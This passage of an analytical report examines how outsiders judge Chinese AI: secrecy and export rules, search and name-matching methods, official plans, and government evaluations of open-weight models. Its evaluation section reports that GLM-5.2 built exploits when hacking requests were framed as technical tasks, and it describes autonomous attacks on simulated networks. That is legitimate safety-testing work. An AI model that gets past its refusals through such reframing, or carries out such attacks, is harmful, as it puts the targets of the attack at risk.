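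The draft is less clear about scientific papers. Published papers are exempt, and the ministry promises automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources, which should help co-authorship continue. But the list of cases with eased requirements doesn't mention publishing a paper for the first time, so it isn't clear whether a developer would need a licence to describe a covered model's training methods in a paper while keeping the weights private.

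In the short term, the rule could instead lead outsiders to overestimate Chinese progress. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to release large models before the rule becomes final. A run of impressive Chinese releases in late 2026 might therefore partly reflect the ministry's timetable, not just a jump in capability.

The catalogue and the exit rules may reinforce each other. If unpublished training methods become a restricted technology, a researcher who shares them with a foreign partner without a licence may be breaking the technology export rules, which is one of the grounds for an exit ban. Nobody yet knows whether officials would apply the rules this way, so cautious researchers may avoid sharing such methods.

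### Barriers on the American side

US policy accounts for part of the difficulty. Companies need a licence to send controlled American goods or technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In an essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke note that the list includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Americans can still read the academy's papers or ask one of its scientists a question, but a university lawyer may advise against anything that looks like collaboration.

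Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also criticise the decision to leave Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study the risks of advanced AI. They want more cooperation with China and argue that it is not racing toward AGI, a view that other analysts reject. Their criticism holds either way, because government specialists who meet regularly learn what their counterparts are worried about, and people who think China is racing should want to know that too.

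American universities also face pressure. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (August 2026), a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city agency 深圳市商务发展促进中心, reported that the US Defense Department had asked 30 universities for a full audit of their work with organisations on its "1286 list". The list names foreign institutions that the department regards as a risk to research security. An audit doesn't prohibit joint papers, but professors who expect to be audited may decide that writing one isn't worth the trouble.

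Visas and conference rules affect who attends in person. Outlook India mentions American visa restrictions on Chinese nationals in strategic industries, and the NeurIPS organisers were responding to American law when they made their March 2026 announcement about papers from sanctioned institutions. When a Chinese speaker misses a conference in California, the audience usually can't tell whether the Chinese government refused permission to leave or the American government refused a visa, so the absence is weak evidence of Chinese secrecy.

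A newer American rule could make it harder for outsiders to learn how much computing power Chinese developers use. Since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department has restricted certain overseas data centres that remotely provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on such centres than other Chinese developers do. A foreign operator knows roughly how many chips a customer rents and for how long. If the rule pushes that work onto machines in China, fewer people abroad will have this information. In the meantime, operators who ask for permission to continue will probably have to tell the US government about their customers, so officials may learn more while other outsiders learn less.

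### American laboratories keep secrets too

Location alone does not determine how much outsiders can see, and a Chinese laboratory can be easier to study than an American one in some respects. In the summer of 2026, a researcher in London with enough hardware could download Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and examine its internals, but could not put any questions to Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

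In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's most advanced models. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on one of them, Fable. In July Mythos was still available only to "trusted" American organisations.

Mythos is an extreme case, but American developers usually say little about their methods. Users of a leading American model see its answers but not its structure, whereas much of the intellectual property in an open-weight model is public, as ChinaTalk points out. Webster observes that American companies keep even their less advanced models closed, while China "apparently shares its best with everyone".

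Outsiders can see which models a company released but not which ones it kept to itself, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all have closed models alongside their open ones. Even with an open-weight release, the developer usually withholds the training data, the steps used to prepare it, and the training code.

Kimi K3 shows the limits of this openness. According to VOA, Moonshot told Chinese media that the model improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that the gains came from distillation. Anyone with the hardware can download K3 and examine the architecture, but they can't determine from the download what was in the training data. Anthropic said in September that it had detected unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Some of the missing evidence is presumably in San Francisco, in Anthropic's records of how its models were used, which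 outsiders can't inspect either.

Outsiders can often see more of a Chinese model than of an American one, but they usually see less of the company behind it. Failed projects, internal arguments and changes of plan tend to come out through former staff, reporters and lawsuits, and all three reveal more in California. Outsiders can therefore judge a released Chinese model's abilities more easily than an American model's, though they may well find it harder to judge what the Chinese company will be able to do next year.

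The openness could also end. ChinaTalk attributes it partly to China's position behind the frontier, because companies that were following closely won trust and users by publishing their weights. Webster adds that a shortage of chips makes it hard for start-ups to serve customers while also training the next model. A Chinese company that took the lead and had plenty of chips would have less reason to publish the weights of its best models, which are the ones outsiders would most want to examine.

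Webster thinks the Chinese government has not decided how to balance open source with security and control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for the world to encourage open source, and some observers took this as an endorsement of open-weight models whatever the risks. But Xi's next point in the same speech was a call for security and control. The October draft fits Webster's view quite well, since it promises to make open releases easy and also gives officials a way to stop them.

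### Location, language and secrecy

Outsiders commonly lack information about Chinese research for three reasons, which people often confuse. One way to separate them is to ask what it would take to get the information. If a translator would be enough, the obstacle is language. If it would take an informal conversation in person with someone who worked on the project, the obstacle is mostly location. If the developer or the government has decided to withhold the information, the obstacle is secrecy, and the information might be just as hard to get if the laboratory were in California.

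DeepSeek keeps its training data secret in much the same way as American companies do. Readers outside China used to struggle with dissertations on CNKI mainly because of the language. Since the 2023 restrictions, deliberate policy may also prevent them from opening the dissertations at all.

Language causes trouble even with documents the government wants people to read, such as the public October draft. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the draft's two-trillion-parameter condition as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information. But Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both treat important data as a separate ground for control. A reader who relied on the newspaper might wrongly conclude that the draft does not cover very large models trained on ordinary data, and so seriously misjudge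 the future of open Chinese models.

Location and secrecy are harder to separate, because location determines which government can impose secrecy. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and the order about Anthropic's models showed that Washington can cut off access too. But an engineer who leaves an American laboratory can usually fly to London and talk about it in general terms, whereas a senior engineer at DeepSeek may need permission to travel abroad. This restriction on travel is the best reason to think that location matters in itself, and it applies to people much more than to documents.

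Language is the easiest of the three obstacles to remove. An analyst who finds nothing in English about a Chinese project should have someone search in Chinese before concluding that anybody hid it. For instance, the Commerce Ministry's explanation of its October draft was on a Chinese technology news site the day the draft came out.

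## Reading Chinese papers, plans and public records

Chinese journals publish thousands of AI papers a year, most of them on routine applications, and officials at every level of government issue plans and announcements. An analyst needs a way to choose what to read before a translator can help. Interpreting the documents is harder, because it is easy to mistake an announcement for an achievement or a slogan for a policy.

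### From search terms to a judgement

For its 2023 study, CSET followed an eight-step procedure that its analysts had developed for surveying a scientific field from open sources.

1. Write search terms in Chinese and English. The analysts divided AGI research into a dozen topics, among them memory, embodiment and reasoning, and checked that the translated terms were authentic.
2. Run the terms through journal databases and the internet. This produced about 500 papers.
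3. Ask specialists to throw out papers that don't belong, such as neuroscience papers with hardly any AI in them.
4. Search again, using the authors, laboratories and grant codes named in the remaining papers.
5. Combine the results and work out which names refer to the same person or institution, so that an institute that changed its name doesn't count as two.
6. Have specialists assess what the papers contain and how good they are, which no count can do.
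7. Identify the leading people and institutions.
8. Judge the state of the field and where it is going.

The fourth step adds more than one might expect. When the analysts searched for other work by selected authors, they found about 130 more papers, which brought the total to 506. The original search terms therefore supplied roughly 376 of the final 850 papers, or 44 percent, so an analyst who stopped after the second step would have missed more than half of the collection. The rest came from sources such as grant codes, institute websites, lists of leading scientists and CNKI's suggestions of related papers.

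Foreigners are most likely to go wrong at the first step, choosing Chinese search terms. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues published a list of bilingual keywords, which they called a first attempt. The list translates "embodiment" as 体现, an everyday verb meaning "to reflect" or "to show", but Chinese AI researchers write 具身, as CSET's later reports do. For "architecture search", the automatic design of neural networks, the list has 建筑搜索, in which 建筑 means the architecture of buildings. It also includes the relative strength index, a stock-trading indicator, probably because its initials are the same as those of recursive self-improvement. A search with terms like these returns many irrelevant papers and misses relevant ones. Anyone who relies on a count of Chinese papers should ask to see the Chinese search terms used to produce it.

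Two other weaknesses are harder to fix. CSET's analysts couldn't read the full text of Chinese theses because Georgetown's library didn't subscribe to them. Judging by the titles, they suspected that theses contained a higher share of relevant work than journals did. They also admitted that outsiders can inspect the 850 papers but can't reproduce the expert opinions used to select them. Different specialists might have chosen a noticeably different set. It would help if two specialists sorted the same sample separately and published how often they agreed.

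### Which papers deserve a closer look

Searching for everything an author has written takes time, so CSET used a points system to choose the authors. A paper earned two points if a specialist approved it. It earned one point for national state funding, and one each for a journal rank, citation count and CNKI download count in the top half of the papers. The analysts adjusted citations and downloads for the paper's age. About a third of the papers earned the three points needed to pass.

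| Example | Expert | Journal | Funding | Citations | Downloads | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, widely downloaded | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Passes |
| Approved, nothing else | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Fails |
| Not approved, three other points | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Passes |
| Not approved, two other points | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Fails |

The four lesser criteria can combine in 16 ways. An approved paper passes in 15 of them and an unapproved paper in only five, so the specialist's opinion strongly affects the result but doesn't fully determine it.

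Some papers fail the rule despite a specialist's approval because they appeared in minor journals, had no national funding, and have few readers or citations. Most of them are probably not very important, but a new idea from a small provincial laboratory would look the same at first, and such work is the most likely to surprise foreigners. The rule favours research that China's scientific establishment already values. This suits a study looking for the main institutions, and the damage was limited because a paper that failed could stay in the collection and the study just didn't search its authors further. An analyst looking for surprises would do better to make a specialist's approval sufficient by itself.

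### Matching names

Chinese journals print authors' names in characters, which usually identify a person well, but English-language journals print them in pinyin, the official romanisation, which loses most of the information. CSET puts the number of common characters at about 7,000. Mandarin has 1,280 syllables counting tones, but romanised names normally leave tones out, which cuts the number to about a third. Each romanised syllable therefore stands for about 16 characters on average. A two-syllable given name could correspond to more than 250 pairs of characters, though parents use far fewer. Surnames don't help much, because they come from only about 200 characters.

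Many journals make authors even harder to identify by shortening given names to initials. The characters 朱松纯 clearly identify the director of BIGAI, but in English he can appear as Zhu Songchun, Zhu S.C. or Zhu S., and the last of these could refer to a great many people.

CSET's analysts could not find the Chinese characters for the names of 30 percent of the first authors in English-language publications, even though one analyst had written a book about the problem. Without the characters, it is hard to connect a person's English papers with their Chinese papers, grants or patents. Matching works worst for lesser-known researchers, so a ranking that depends on it will make the famous ones look more dominant than they are.

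The usual remedy is to look for a second detail that supports the identification, such as an email address at the right institute, a regular co-author or a Chinese home page. Chinese papers can also help, since their reference lists often include the same research group's English papers. A match based on a romanised name alone is only a guess, as the merged career records of DeepSeek's authors showed.

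### A permanent watch

In 2022, Hannas and colleagues described a prototype "watchboard" for Chinese AI, a set of indicators that analysts check continuously for signs of progress toward general AI, whereas a survey describes the field at one moment. It starts from a database of people, institutions and the links between them. The analysts turn their indicators into 100 to 200 search terms, including the names of selected scientists, and periodically run these against the database, large collections of scientific papers, and news and internet sources. New matches produce alerts, which a person must assess. Hannas and colleagues estimated that eleven people could run the watchboard.

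It is hard to decide what to watch for. Analysts know roughly which steps a country has to take to build nuclear weapons, but nobody has built AGI, and researchers disagree about what it would be. Hannas and colleagues therefore settled for signs of activity. The left-hand column below lists some of their indicators, each of which has both a worrying explanation and a mundane one.

| Indicator | Worrying explanation | Dull explanation |
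|---|---|---|
| A leading researcher or line of research disappears | The work has become secret | The researcher retired, changed jobs or gave up on the idea |
| An institute expands its buildings | A large programme is starting | Local officials wanted a construction project |
| The police or state security ministry buys AI software | The state is using advanced AI | It needed an ordinary surveillance tool |
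| Specialists arrive from abroad | A programme is importing skills it lacks | A university filled some vacancies |
| Articles defining "intelligence" suddenly multiply | Scientists expect general AI soon | The subject is in fashion |

Hannas and colleagues cited Xiamen University as a success for their method. A project there to build an artificial brain ended around 2011, and a 2017 survey of the world's AGI projects dropped the university from its list. When they searched again in 2021, they found a revived AI institute with unusually many permanent or potentially permanent posts, research links to China's largest technology companies, and a steady output of papers on AGI topics. They admitted that they had not found a "hot" AGI programme, but thought the difference probably didn't matter.

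That conclusion gives the method too much credit. The searches showed that people at Xiamen worked on subjects that might matter for AGI, which is true of most large computer science departments. An indicator is useful only if it is usually absent where there is no AGI programme. One could check this by running the same searches on a similar university that nobody suspects of having one.

### Grants, purchases, jobs and patents

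Some records are more trustworthy than a press release because somebody produced them for another purpose, often to spend money.

Grant records are among the best sources. Hannas and colleagues compiled an incomplete list of National Natural Science Foundation grants for AI projects related to the brain. For 2018 it contained 69 grants worth $8.1 million, an average of about $118,000. They left two other grants, both to professors at a Wuhan university, out of the totals because they were unusually large. One was worth $2.8 million, and the other, for a brain-mapping system, was worth $10.2 million, more than the 69 listed grants combined. They recognised only later that this money was an early sign of an AI centre they had missed. Anyone watching for new programmes should investigate unusually large grants, even if excluding them gives a more sensible average. The grant amounts understate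 spending because local bodies typically add their own money.

Procurement notices show what a public institution wanted to buy, and award notices often list the supplier and price. A published contract for servers makes a university's announcement of a computing cluster much more believable. But private companies such as DeepSeek have no general duty to publish their purchases, and public bodies can withhold sensitive ones. The notices are therefore most useful for assessing state institutes and universities, which already publish a lot.

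Job advertisements can help date a laboratory's development. BIGAI was founded in September 2020, but Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, note that it was still advertising for staff in early 2021. An analyst who treated it as fully working from its founding would have been several months early. An advertisement can also show which skills a laboratory lacks, though not whether anyone took the job.

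Patent applications give inventors' names in Chinese characters, which helps distinguish people whose names look the same in the Latin alphabet. China normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, which is a long time in AI. An application shows only that someone claims an invention. The number of applications is also a poor measure of progress, because local governments subsidized filing for years, and companies may prefer to keep a valuable training method secret.

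Laboratory websites and local-government announcements are the most detailed sources, but analysts should treat them with the most caution. An institute's website can show its organisation chart, partners and research aims. Local officials want investment and approval from above, so they have a strong incentive to describe a project generously. Pages can also disappear, so an analyst should save a dated copy of anything important.

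### What Wuhan announced and what it showed

*Wuhan's AI Development* is a useful example because it draws on nearly all of these records. Hannas and colleagues argue that the inland city of Wuhan is the test bed for an alternative route to AGI, in which AI learns by interacting with a real city or a close simulation of one.

In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for Wuhan's industry. In November 2022 Peking University's new Wuhan institute took on the task of building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society for testing public policies. Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's director and the Wuhan institute's chief scientist, presented version 1.0 of the simulator in October 2024.

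| What officials, developers or local media announced | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Two neighbouring computing centres are running | Maps and photographs show both buildings |
| The supercomputing centre is among the world's best | In November 2024 it came first and second in two tests of the Graph 500, an international ranking |
| The AI centre grew from 100 to 400 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) | No outside measurement in the study |
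| The AI centre serves 300 companies | The study names a few users |
| The simulator models millions of people and accurately deduces how society works | No comparison with real events in the study |

The Graph 500 ranking is the strongest outside evidence, but it has little to do with AGI. It tests how quickly a computer can search large networks of data, which is different from training an AI model. The ranking is also for the supercomputing centre, which mainly serves fields such as aerospace, gene sequencing and defence, rather than the AI centre next door, which hosts the Institute of Automation's large model, Zidong Taichu.

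The AI centre's customer figures don't establish a growth rate because they may count different things: more than 80 "industrial consortium partners" in December 2022, 270 "users" in March 2023 and 300 "companies" in September 2024. Figures for the city's computing capacity also need care. Hannas and colleagues cite a projection of 30 exaflops (30,000 petaflops) for Wuhan in 2025, but the headline of their source, a December 2024 newspaper article, put the whole province at just over 10 exaflops.

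They also say that a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation confirmed state backing for the simulator. In the passage they quote, the foundation invites research on realistic simulations with many AI agents but mentions neither Wuhan nor the simulator. This shows that the foundation wanted to fund such research, but not that it funded this project.

The study makes a good case that serious institutions intend to do this and have committed buildings, computers and senior scientists to it. It gives almost no evidence that the simulator works, or that contact with the city has made any AI system more general. To show that the simulator works, the developers could publish a forecast of how residents will respond to a new policy and compare it with what happens. To show that contact with the city makes AI more general, they would need a system that gets better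 at unfamiliar tasks as it learns from the city. Later in 2025, *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues) recommended that the United States and its allies benchmark China's claims, and the Wuhan project needs that kind of testing.

### How to read a plan

An official plan is better evidence of priorities than of results, and how much it shows depends largely on who issued it. Hannas and colleagues traced the term "embodied intelligence" through documents and events. Beijing's city government used it in May 2023 in its measures for promoting general AI. In March 2025 Premier Li Qiang included it in his annual report to the national legislature for the first time, and some ten provinces and cities used it or related terms in their own reports. By October 2025 it had reached a plenary meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Its rise from city to national level shows that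 it had become more important to officials.

It is less clear why Chinese officials support embodied intelligence. A grading guide that China's National Library of Standards issued in October 2024 made AGI the final stage of embodied intelligence. But Beijing's city plan of February 2025 set ordinary industrial targets, including about 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan. An official can support robots enthusiastically because local factories need them, without having AGI in mind.

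The name "Beijing" can also mislead. Foreign writers use it for China's central government, but the city of Beijing has its own government, which has issued some of the most explicit AGI policies. The Jamestown Foundation's article on "Beijing's AI strategy" uses the name in both senses. The city's policies show what its officials want to fund, but they are only indirect evidence about the national leadership, even though city officials are unlikely to contradict it.

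### Does the central government want AGI?

The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI has become central to China's national strategy. It cites Xi Jinping's 2018 call for scientists to enter AI's uncharted territory, AGI programmes in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai, and the AI+ policy of August 2025, which sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It says the emphasis on practical uses is compatible with pursuing AGI, because spreading AI through the economy and advancing the frontier support each other.

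The local documents are good evidence of government support for AGI, since they use the term 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) and attach money or computing power to it. The national documents are weaker evidence. The Jamestown Foundation concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018. The passages it quotes from the AI+ policy are about AI agents, scientific models and new kinds of company, and the foundation itself makes the connection to AGI. A reader who doesn't already believe that capable general models are a step toward AGI will read the policy as a plan for modernising the economy.

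Sceptics rely partly on how Chinese authorities explain their own terms. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether China is pursuing AGI. The believer pointed out that in spring 2023 the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能, the first time top leaders had used the term. It can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The sceptic replied that a couple of months later an article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained the term by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI. The industry ministry then made the subject a funding priority, but listed it alongside the metaverse and asked for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, a tiny number by American standards. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, particularly on government policy.

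Others have reached similar conclusions. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that China puts long-term development first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes competition over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. It says AGI is discussed less in China than in America, with exceptions including the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba.

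The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promised "extraordinary measures", which MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) interpreted as covering AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is hard to reconcile with Jamestown Foundation's view that AGI had been a national goal since 2017, and the disagreement again depends on how one translates the Chinese term.

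The plan's clause on exploring paths toward 通用人工智能 follows a call for innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence and groups of cooperating systems. A contributor to an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, noted that the clause takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. By contrast, the draft mentions AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. Another contributor to the discussion replied that a five-year plan still matters more than the 2017 AI plan, because it sets the government's main priorities, which usually affect officials' promotions. Officials therefore have a reason to act on the clause, but it requires little of them.

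The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that the plan puts the use of AI first, rather than focusing exclusively on frontier research. The word "exclusively" leaves room for both. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati expected planners to bet heavily on robots and brain-computer interfaces, which could be industrial products or steps toward AGI.

Most of the evidence is consistent with both views. A government would put AI into factories whether it wanted AGI or only better factories, so documents about factories can't settle the argument. The sceptics' documents prove that the government wants practical uses, but it may want AGI as well. Documents cited by the other side prove that AGI has official supporters and some public money, which doesn't show that the leadership expects to build it soon. The Jamestown Foundation's argument that pursuing practical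 uses and pursuing AGI reinforce each other may well be right, but if practical policies also count as evidence for an AGI strategy, it is hard to imagine a policy that would count against one.

A government racing to AGI would probably concentrate chips, money and leading researchers in a few very large projects. That would make little sense if it mainly wanted AI in hospitals and factories, so the presence or absence of such a concentration is better evidence of its aims. ChinaTalk found none in early 2025 and said that its appearance, together with a change of tone in public statements, would be a reason to reconsider. Its absence from public records is only moderately good evidence against a race, because the government might hide such a project.

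Strong Chinese models are weaker evidence that the government wants AGI than they seem. A 2026 essay in The Wire China, published after the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, called it a misconception that Beijing's interest in practical uses means China does not believe in AGI. The models do show that some companies are working close to the frontier. But before the five-year plan mentioned AGI, the founders of those companies had already said they wanted it, so the companies' success doesn't reveal what the State Council wants.

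Public documents up to the spring of 2026 best fit the view that the central government supports AGI as one line of research within a policy mainly about using AI. Confidence in this view is moderate, and a budget or large computing project devoted to AGI would be a better reason to revise it than another speech.

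## Testing the models that Chinese developers release

After Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, outsiders could test the model on problems that nobody at Z.ai had chosen. Outsiders can get no better evidence about Chinese AI than such tests. A paper or a plan contains only what its writers chose to include, but two testers who distrust each other can run the same weights on the same tasks and compare results.

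Few people have the hardware to test these models. Kimi K3 fills about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites one configuration that needs at least 64 AI chips. Governments and well-funded institutes run the most thorough tests.

Their tests cover language models, so they provide no evidence about BIGAI's virtual child or Wuhan's social simulator. They are less useful to a reader who expects AGI to come from that kind of research.

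### How a test works

The US government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST explained this in September 2025, when CAISI published its first such evaluation, of DeepSeek's models. NIST also describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. That is a reason to look closely at how CAISI gets its results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

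CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure for testing a released model. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on servers they controlled. They used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. To check their set-up, they then repeated two of Z.ai's published results, on a science test and a mathematics test. A much lower score would have suggested a fault in the set-up.

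Every model gets the same tasks. For tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a program, every model also uses the same agent software, which lets it run commands and see the results. Each has the same limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On the longest tasks, the limit is a million weighted tokens, where tokens the model writes count in full and tokens it reads count for much less.

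The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts depending on the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, found that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Comparing models on equal token budgets is the right way to find out which is more capable, but it understates how useful a cheap model is to someone who can afford many attempts.

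Small details of the test set-up also affect the results. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. A careless tester can therefore make a model look several months older than it is. CAISI also tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers can't switch these safeguards off, so on tasks that trigger refusals, such as hacking, the gap between the American and Chinese models they use may be smaller than CAISI reports.

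### Questions the model may have seen

A model that was trained on a benchmark's questions can score well without having the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. The most direct way to check for this would be to search the training data, but developers usually withhold it. NVIDIA's page on Kimi K3 lists even the size of the training data as undisclosed.

Testers therefore keep some questions private. CAISI built a private test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and hidden checks show whether the new version works. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of real software problems, so any developer could have trained on it, deliberately or by accident. The scores below come from CAISI's evaluations of GLM-5.2 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) published in May.

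| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 90% | 80% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 73% | 41% |

The two Chinese models trail GPT-5.5 by about 6 or 7 points on the public test and by about 35 on the private one. These scores don't show whether the Chinese models had seen the public questions or are simply weaker at unfamiliar programming. A harder test can widen the gaps between models even if none of them had seen the public questions. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pair of scores, and Opus 4.8 also does far worse on PortBench. Whatever the cause, the public test makes the Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are on new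 work.

Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.2 has the same problem. The company put the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.7 on a public coding test run by an outside firm, vals.ai, but well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The claim is nearly true on public tests, so Z.ai didn't need to invent anything to make it.

Outsiders must take private tests partly on trust. For example, CAISI has not released PortBench's tasks, so nobody else can check whether they are fair. It helps when a second institute gets a similar result with different tasks, as UK AISI later did for GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

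### When there is nothing to download

If a developer offers only paid online access, the tester has to send questions to the developer's computers. The developer can change the model without notice or add hidden instructions and filters. It can also keep a copy of the questions, which spoils a private test for the next model. CAISI avoided all online services when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and warned that tests run through them might give different results, especially on safeguards.

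Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model between those dates. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way Moonshot hosted it limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so their margin of error was wider than for other models.

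ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

Two weeks before the GLM-5.2 figure, CAISI had reported 21.4 percent for the same model on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9. The later figure is almost three standard errors higher. Published error margins cover chance variation in tasks and attempts but not changes in the set-up, which may have mattered more here.

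Tests through online access will become more common if more Chinese companies keep their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen 4. American developers let CAISI test versions of their closed models with safeguards disabled. A Chinese developer seems very unlikely to do the same for the US government.

### What CAISI found

After its first DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro six months later is more informative because it estimates how far the model lagged behind American ones. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

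Each figure depends on the tests used to produce it. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks: a set of science problems and all three mathematics competitions. It lost badly on PortBench, on hacking challenges (32 percent against 46) and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles meant to be unfamiliar (46 percent against 63). An analyst who cared only about mathematics could reasonably say V4 was two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good reason to prefer its figure to the developer's.

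To combine the nine results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, then scales them so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76 percent chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93 percent chance.

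The formula assumes that a stronger model is stronger at everything by the same amount. V4 doesn't fit this assumption, since it was ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics but far behind on puzzles. Its overall score averages unlike abilities, so it would change if CAISI didn't weight the five subject areas equally.

In July CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. CAISI's April estimate of the gap was two months longer, but the two estimates can't be compared directly because CAISI changed its benchmarks in between. It dropped the puzzles on which V4 did so poorly and added ExploitBench. On the seven tests outside hacking that CAISI reported for both models, GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only at hacking. Dropping the puzzles also made the evaluation less useful for judging progress toward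 AGI, since they came closest to testing whether a model can handle something new.

CAISI's tests of security and safeguards gave mixed results. None of the publicly known attacks it tried could take control of GLM-5.2 while the model was working as an agent, and the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused to build exploits when CAISI presented the work as a technical task, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Outsiders can keep looking for such behaviour in an open-weight model indefinitely.

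### The British result on hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The institute had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The institute used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded beginners to problems that need a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

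In the second kind of test, a model had to attack a simulated company network without human help. The main example has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released. V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, so the headline range of 4 to 7 months slightly understates it.

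UK AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the attacks are arguably the better guide to AGI, because they require a model to follow a plan over many steps. Kimi K3 later reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

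The institute warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### Working out a lag

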